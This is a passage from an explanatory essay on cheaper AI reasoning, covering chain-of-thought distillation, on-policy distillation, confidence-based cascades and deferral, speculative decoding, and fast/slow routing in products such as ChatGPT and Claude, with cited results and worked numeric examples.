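The most common way to distil slow reasoning today uses a single large model rather than a team. The large model writes long chains of thought, and a smaller student model trains on them. DeepSeek popularised this in January 2025, when it released students of its reasoning model R1. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, students with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, after training on 800,000 of R1's solutions. A later 8-billion-parameter student of an updated R1 reached 86%.

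Smaller student models often do worse. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students of different sizes on two teachers' solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One teacher wrote long, reflective solutions and the other short ones. The researchers averaged each student's scores over five mathematics tests.

| Student (Qwen2.5) | Long solutions | Short solutions |
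|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Training the 3-billion-parameter student on a mixture of one long solution to four short ones brought its score to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone. Limited capacity is the natural explanation, and Li and colleagues add that small models may lack the mathematical knowledge needed to follow the long solutions.

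Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiment and included the students' scores before training. Most of the students scored worse after training, so the original comparison largely measured which students had declined less. They also objected that the training data contained only problems that both teachers could solve, which removed much of the stronger teacher's advantage.

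They then tested 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute everything it had solved. Distillation now usually helped. Small students learned better from the short-solution teacher on only two of the ten tasks where training consistently worked. When the teachers differed in size instead, small students learned better from the weaker one on eight of eleven tasks, but when the stronger teacher had a large lead, its students were still better or about as good. These results come mostly from single runs on small test sets, and Kajitsuka and colleagues chose the tasks because distillation seemed likely to help.

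Very small students may copy the style of long reasoning without gaining its benefit. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions that ranged from long to short. In 41 of 54 settings, the students scored lower after this training than before it. Those trained on long solutions used words such as "wait" and "recheck" as their teachers did, but often ran out of space before answering. Removing a few directions from the weight changes largely eliminated this style, but no such edit raised average accuracy above its level before the training. Each student trained on only about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, so the cause could be too little data as much as too little capacity.

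### Grading the student's own text

A student trained only on its teacher's text learns what to write after correct steps, because the teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes. When the student does make one, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further errors more likely.

Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the student slips on 1% of them. If it recovers at once, about one step in 100 is wrong. If it never recovers, every step from the first slip onward is wrong, an average of 37 steps. Only 37% of solutions have no errors. For small error rates, the number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, so the problem is worst in long chains of thought.

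On-policy distillation, which can also train long prompts into a model's weights, addresses this by having the teacher grade every token that the student writes. The version in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities only for the tokens that the student chose. If the student writes x₁, …, xₙ in answer to a question q, the loss is the average over such answers of

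Σᵢ [log s(xᵢ | q, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) − log t(xᵢ | q, x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]

where s and t are the student's and teacher's probabilities. This estimates the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. A token to which the student gave 0.6 and the teacher 0.03 adds log 20, or about 3.0, while a token on which they agree adds nothing.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, although the cubes would melt. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning but hardly penalise the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would give the student only a signal that the whole solution was wrong.

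The main experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 400,000 solutions from a larger reasoning model and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. The table compares two ways of raising that score to 70%, with computation measured in arithmetic operations.

| Further training | Score | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, up to 2 million solutions (extrapolated) | About 70% | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
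| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation used about a ninth as much computation as fine-tuning if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if someone had to generate them. The fine-tuning figure assumes an earlier trend would have continued. The computation figures assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the actual teacher was a trained model the same size as the student, which did slightly better. The student was therefore large enough to copy it.

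The developers of Qwen3 had earlier reported a similar saving in compute over reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the same competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, but both methods also raised scores on difficult science questions, from 55.6% to 61.3% with reinforcement learning and to 63.3% with distillation.

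Copying a skill can take much less training than discovering it. Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into the original model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. In another run, the student nearly matched the teacher after training on its own attempts at a single problem. This is an especially favourable case because the teacher and student started from the same weights.

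The same method can shorten the chains of thought that make reasoning models slow. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student model learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning and kept its performance, without any reward for correct answers.

A team of agents is harder to use as this kind of teacher because it returns a conversation and an answer, not a probability for each token the student writes. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several specialist teachers, but they don't work together, since each question goes to only one of them. AgentArk's process-aware distillation is a partial substitute because its reward model learns from the debates and then scores the student's own solutions. This method added 1.62 points on GSM8K, compared with 0.99 for one in which the student learned from its own solutions without a team.

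## Systems that keep the slow method for some questions

A fast model that falls short of the slow system can still replace it on most questions if the slow system handles the rest. Deferral means passing a question from the fast model to the slow system, and a cascade is a series of models, each of which can defer to the next. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) traces the underlying idea, a model that may decline to answer, to work by Chow in the 1950s. A cascade runs the slow system only on the questions that the fast model passes on, whereas Go and chess programs use their networks to guide a search on every move.

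### Deferral by confidence

In the simplest cascade, the fast model answers every question and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the slow system answers instead. Let c₁ be the cost of the fast model, c₂ the cost of the slow system and r the share of questions deferred. As *Conformal Cascade* (2026) shows, the expected cost per question is

c₁ + r · c₂

Suppose the fast model is 85% accurate and uses 1 unit of compute per question, while the slow system is 97% accurate and uses 100. The fast model defers the 20% of questions on which it is least confident to the slow system, and these contain 70% of its errors. Out of 1,000 questions, the fast model alone would get 150 wrong. It defers 105 of those and keeps 45. If the slow system is right on 97% of the 200 deferred questions, it gets 6 wrong. The cascade therefore makes 51 errors, for an accuracy of 94.9%, and uses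 an average of 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 units of compute per question.

Questions that are hard for the fast model are often hard for the slow system too. The slow system makes 30 errors per 1,000 questions, and in the worst case all 30 are among the 200 deferred. The fast model may also be confident in many of its wrong answers, so that the deferred questions contain only 40% of its errors. The cost is 21 in every row of this table:

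| Case | Errors the fast model keeps | Errors by the slow system | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 | 6 | 94.9% |
| Deferred questions are harder | 45 | 30 | 92.5% |
| Confident errors are missed | 90 | 6 | 90.4% |
| Both | 90 | 30 | 88.0% |
| Deferred questions chosen at random | 120 | 6 | 87.4% |

If both problems occur, the cascade costs 21 times as much as the fast model and is only three points more accurate.

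The last few points of accuracy also take a lot of compute. In the original example, the first 20 units of extra compute add 9.9 points. If confidence no longer helps find the 45 remaining errors, gaining the last 2.1 points requires deferring every question, which takes another 80 units.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which questions to defer. If the fast model in our example gave every answer 85% confidence, it would be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help choose between questions. A model that gave every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong one 59% would be badly calibrated, but deferring every question with confidence below 60% would catch every error.

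Deferral depends most on how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is useful for setting the threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1,000 units and deferring subtracts 100. Deferring is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the slow system is right 97% of the time, the fast model should defer whenever its own chance of being right is below 87%. That rule works only if the fast model is right 87% of the time when it reports 87% confidence. An alternative is to set the threshold using questions with known answers. In *Conformal Cascade*, the user chooses an acceptable error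 rate, and the fast model lists the answers it can't rule out. The cascade accepts the fast model's answer only if the list has exactly one entry.

### A cascade that marks students' work

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades on 2,100 marking decisions from Khan Academy, an online education provider. Each decision was about whether a school student's conversation with a chatbot showed understanding of a particular mathematical idea. Three experts had judged every case, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The small models answered without extended reasoning and then output a confidence score from 0 to 100. The large models used a high level of reasoning.

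Accuracy here is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts after allowing for chance.

| Small model → large model | Small alone | Large alone | AUROC of the small model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.678 |

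The Claude cascade scored 0.802, cost 76% less than sending everything to the large model, and was 61% faster on average. The Gemini cascade could not reach its large model's accuracy at any threshold, because the small model's confidence scores took only three different values, all close to 100.

The Claude result is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Haiku was already close to Opus and the cascade recovered only about half of the difference between them. Burleigh also chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's, so the design allowed a small loss. Someone marking millions of conversations would probably still accept that loss for a quarter of the cost.

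Haiku's confidence averaged 83% instead of 91% on the 10% of decisions where the experts disagreed. This is reassuring about its confidence, but a larger model may not help much with cases that experts can't agree on.

### Questions that are hard for both models

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, measured how much this shared difficulty matters. He built cascades from a pool of eight language models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine ways of scoring confidence. At the same average budget, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

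Bouchard also proved a formula for how much a confidence score helps. For each of the two systems, let

G = A(1 − A)(AUROC − ½)

where A is the system's accuracy and the AUROC measures how well the *fast* model's confidence predicts whether that system is right. Averaged over all deferral rates from 0 to 100%, the accuracy gained over deferring at random is

G(fast) − G(slow)

In our example, A(1 − A) is 0.1275 for the fast model and 0.0291 for the slow system. If the fast model's confidence predicts its own errors with an AUROC of 0.8 but does not predict the slow system's errors, the average gain is 3.8 points. If it also predicts the slow system's errors, with an AUROC of 0.9, the gain falls to 2.7 points. If the slow system were only 90% accurate, the gain with the same AUROCs would be just 0.2 points, because the cascade would mostly defer questions that neither system could answer.

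To test this, Bouchard simulated confidence scores that all predicted the current model's errors with an AUROC of 0.9, much better than the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real scores. Some simulated scores reflected only that model's errors, while others mostly reflected how many of the other models failed on the question. In cascades of up to three models, switching from the first kind to the second cut the gain over random deferral from 4.5 points to 1.4 on a test of general knowledge. On competition mathematics, the gain fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, which is worse than deferring at random.

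More deferral can lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that look for several types of false statement in text. For three types, accuracy was highest when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of items and fell when it deferred more. For another type, any deferral made the results worse.

A specialised student may also be better than the system it defers to. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), one version of a small trained model was 94.1% accurate alone and 92.9% accurate when it passed the tenth of cases it was least confident about to a general model with 31 billion parameters. Several students of prompting procedures also scored higher than the procedures they learned from, so deferring to those procedures might have lowered their scores too.

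The slow system can also be a team of agents that debate. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), one agent answers first, and its confidence is the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. The debate starts only if this confidence is at or below a threshold. *iMAD* (2025) is similar but also uses other features of the first answer, because wrong answers can have high confidence. Skipping a debate saves tokens and, as the earlier results on debate suggest, may improve accuracy.

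### Training a student to defer

Most cascades use models that nobody trained to work together. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, added a training stage that makes the small model more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong. The loss is

L = α · L_right + (1 − α) · L_wrong

L_right is the usual cross-entropy, applied only to the examples that the small model currently answers correctly. L_wrong applies to the other examples and is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and an equal split among all the answers. If the model wrongly gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, L_wrong is 0.30. It falls to zero when each answer has a probability of one third. L_wrong therefore trains the model to be unsure on these examples without teaching it the right answer.

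A low α improved deferral in image classification, language and combined image-and-text tasks, but it reduced the small model's own accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe the model as unlearning hard questions to concentrate on easy ones. That is a good trade only if the slow system is always available, since otherwise the small model must sometimes work alone. Telling a language model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably help.

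*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) changes the distillation loss to count only the tokens that the small or the large model predicts correctly, so the student uses no capacity on tokens that neither can predict. A third approach leaves the small model's answers unchanged and improves the confidence score. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) did this using the small model's internal states and a prediction of the large model's confidence, which reduced deferrals by up to 42.5%.

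### Speculative decoding

A cascade depends on the fast model to notice its own mistakes. Speculative decoding avoids this by having the large model check every token. It speeds up text generation without changing the distribution of the text, as *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proved. If q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the small and large models give to token y, the method works as follows:

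1. The small model drafts a few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model calculates its own probabilities at all the drafted positions in one forward pass.
3. Starting from the first drafted token, the software accepts each token y with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token. The replacement's probabilities are proportional to p(y) − q(y) wherever that is positive.

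The large model can check several draft tokens at once because they are already written. If it accepts the whole draft, the same forward pass also provides one extra token.

Suppose the next token is an answer to the question about salt and sugar:

| Token | Small model, q | Large model, p | Drafted and accepted | Chosen as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
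| Salt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The small model drafts "sugar" too often, so the software rejects a quarter of those drafts and always replaces them with "salt". In general, if the small model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the token is drafted and accepted with probability min(p, q). Replacements add p − min(p, q), so the total is p, whatever q is. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from single tokens to whole sequences.

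The correct replacement rule is essential. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that many systems use a simpler rule, which draws the replacement from p itself. In the example, that rule would produce "sugar" 72% of the time instead of 60%.

A poor small model slows the system down but does not make it less accurate. The chance of accepting a token is 0.8 in the example. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains that, in general, this chance equals one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. It measures how closely the student matches its teacher, so a student that is more accurate than its teacher but often disagrees with it is a worse drafter than a faithful copy.

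If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass of the large model yields an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

The real figure is usually lower because acceptance falls towards the end of a draft, as *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found. The large model still processes every token in the final text, plus some it rejects, so the method saves time without reducing computation.

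### Why the guarantee does not cover a tree of calls

Speculative decoding needs a slow system that can check a proposed answer much faster than it can produce one. A large language model can do this for proposed next tokens, because one forward pass gives the exact probability of each. A tree of subquestions has no equally fast check. If a student proposes "sugar" as the final answer, the probability that the tree would have produced "sugar" depends on every subquestion and subanswer it could have contained. Estimating that probability means running the tree many times, which is slower than running it once to get an answer.

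If every call in the tree uses speculative decoding, each call produces text with exactly the large model's distribution, so the tree's output distribution is also unchanged. But speculative decoding doesn't reduce the number of calls, which stays at 40 for a tree of 40 calls.

A student could also guess the subanswers, which would let the call above start before the calls below had finished. If the real subanswers matched the guesses, the system would keep the work, and otherwise it would rerun that call. The final answers would have the right distribution, but every slow call would still have to run. Accepting the student's guesses without running the slow calls would save computation, but the right distribution would no longer be guaranteed. The same is true if a large model only judges whether the student's answer looks right.

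### Routers and adjustable thinking

A router chooses between fast and slow modes before either has answered. Some routers learn to predict how much a question will benefit from reasoning, and *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes one that uses reasoning only when the predicted gain exceeds a threshold. A router avoids generating fast answers that would be discarded, but it has less information than a cascade, which can examine the fast answer before choosing. *HRBench* (2026) describes a third option, in which a model starts in one mode and can switch partway through, depending on its partial answer.

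In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, it combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct.

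In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic model switching for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief news summary, says that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred faster answers. If that is correct, the router failed commercially because it made answers slower, even if they were better. The Decoder adds that many users found the router opaque and that it did not always choose the most capable model.

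Newer products give users more control and often put fast and slow modes in one model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider for paying users, with the same model giving both instant and more considered answers, and a "Think" button for free users. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it continues to think, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). GPT-6 Pro can use several agents in parallel on parts of a task, so the same product offers both a fast model and an amplified system.

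Anthropic's Claude decides whether to think about each request. *Steering thinking* lists five effort levels. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at the lowest level, almost always thinks at the default level, and always thinks at the top two. Anthropic warns that making Claude think less often may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning, and advises developers to measure the effect on their own work. According to Google Cloud, Google's Gemini 3 models have a similar setting and also adjust their thinking by default.

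The fast mode of such a model may still do some reasoning before it answers, unlike a student that answers directly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the fast mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME. The model scored 63% with thinking on, using an average of 11,394 tokens, and 24% with thinking off, using 4,062. The slow mode therefore used less than three times as many tokens as the fast one in this test, far below the ratio of 100 in our example.

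### Delay, uneven quality and confident errors

Waits can be very uneven even when the average is 21 seconds. If the fast model takes one second and the slow system 100, four users in five wait one second and the fifth waits 101. A router that sent the fifth user's question straight to the slow system would save only one second. A voice assistant or a classroom chatbot may not be able to use the slow system at all.

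Accuracy also differs between accepted and deferred answers. In the original example, the fast model's accepted answers are 94.4% accurate and the deferred ones 97%. If the deferred questions are harder, their accuracy may be only 85%. In that case, someone who sees that the system has taken longer might reasonably trust the answer more, even though it is less reliable.

The most serious weakness of these systems is that they rely on the fast model to detect its own errors, which some kinds of distillation make harder. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, students trained only on their teacher's top choice for each token became overconfident. Repeated training on majority votes can be even worse. In the earlier invented example, it left the student as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one, so no confidence threshold could separate them. Before that training, the student's confidence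 would have been low enough to send both questions to the slow method.

A confidence threshold set on ordinary questions may also fail on unfamiliar ones if the student is wrong more often but just as confident. For example, the digit classifier trained without any 3s would be a risky first stage in a cascade if it classified a 3 as an 8 with high confidence.

### Training on the deferred questions

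When the student defers a question, the slow system's answer can be reused to train the student without extra slow calls. These questions are useful for training because the student was unsure of them. If retraining lets the student defer 10% of questions instead of 20%, the average compute per question in our example falls from 21 to 11.

*From Deferral to Learning* describes a system that reuses the slow answers without changing the student's weights. When the strong model handles a deferred question, the system stores its strategy for the student to read when similar questions come up. This takes effect immediately, but it makes the student's prompts longer, and the student must still be able to apply the strategy.

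Deferred questions are a biased sample, however. The 45 errors that the student made confidently never reach the slow system, so retraining doesn't correct them directly, and it may make them harder to find if it raises the student's confidence generally. One remedy is to send a random 1% of the accepted answers to the slow system as well. Over a million questions, that adds 8,000 slow calls, which raises the average cost from 21 to 21.8 and should reveal about 450 confident errors. The developer can also use the sample to estimate how many such errors remain, and needs that estimate to reset the threshold after each round of training.

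The slow system's errors also become training targets. If it is 97% accurate on the deferred questions, 3% of the new targets are wrong. If all its errors fall on those questions, 15% are wrong. A student that learns these wrong answers well will stop deferring the questions, so they will no longer reach the slow system, which might answer them differently on another attempt.
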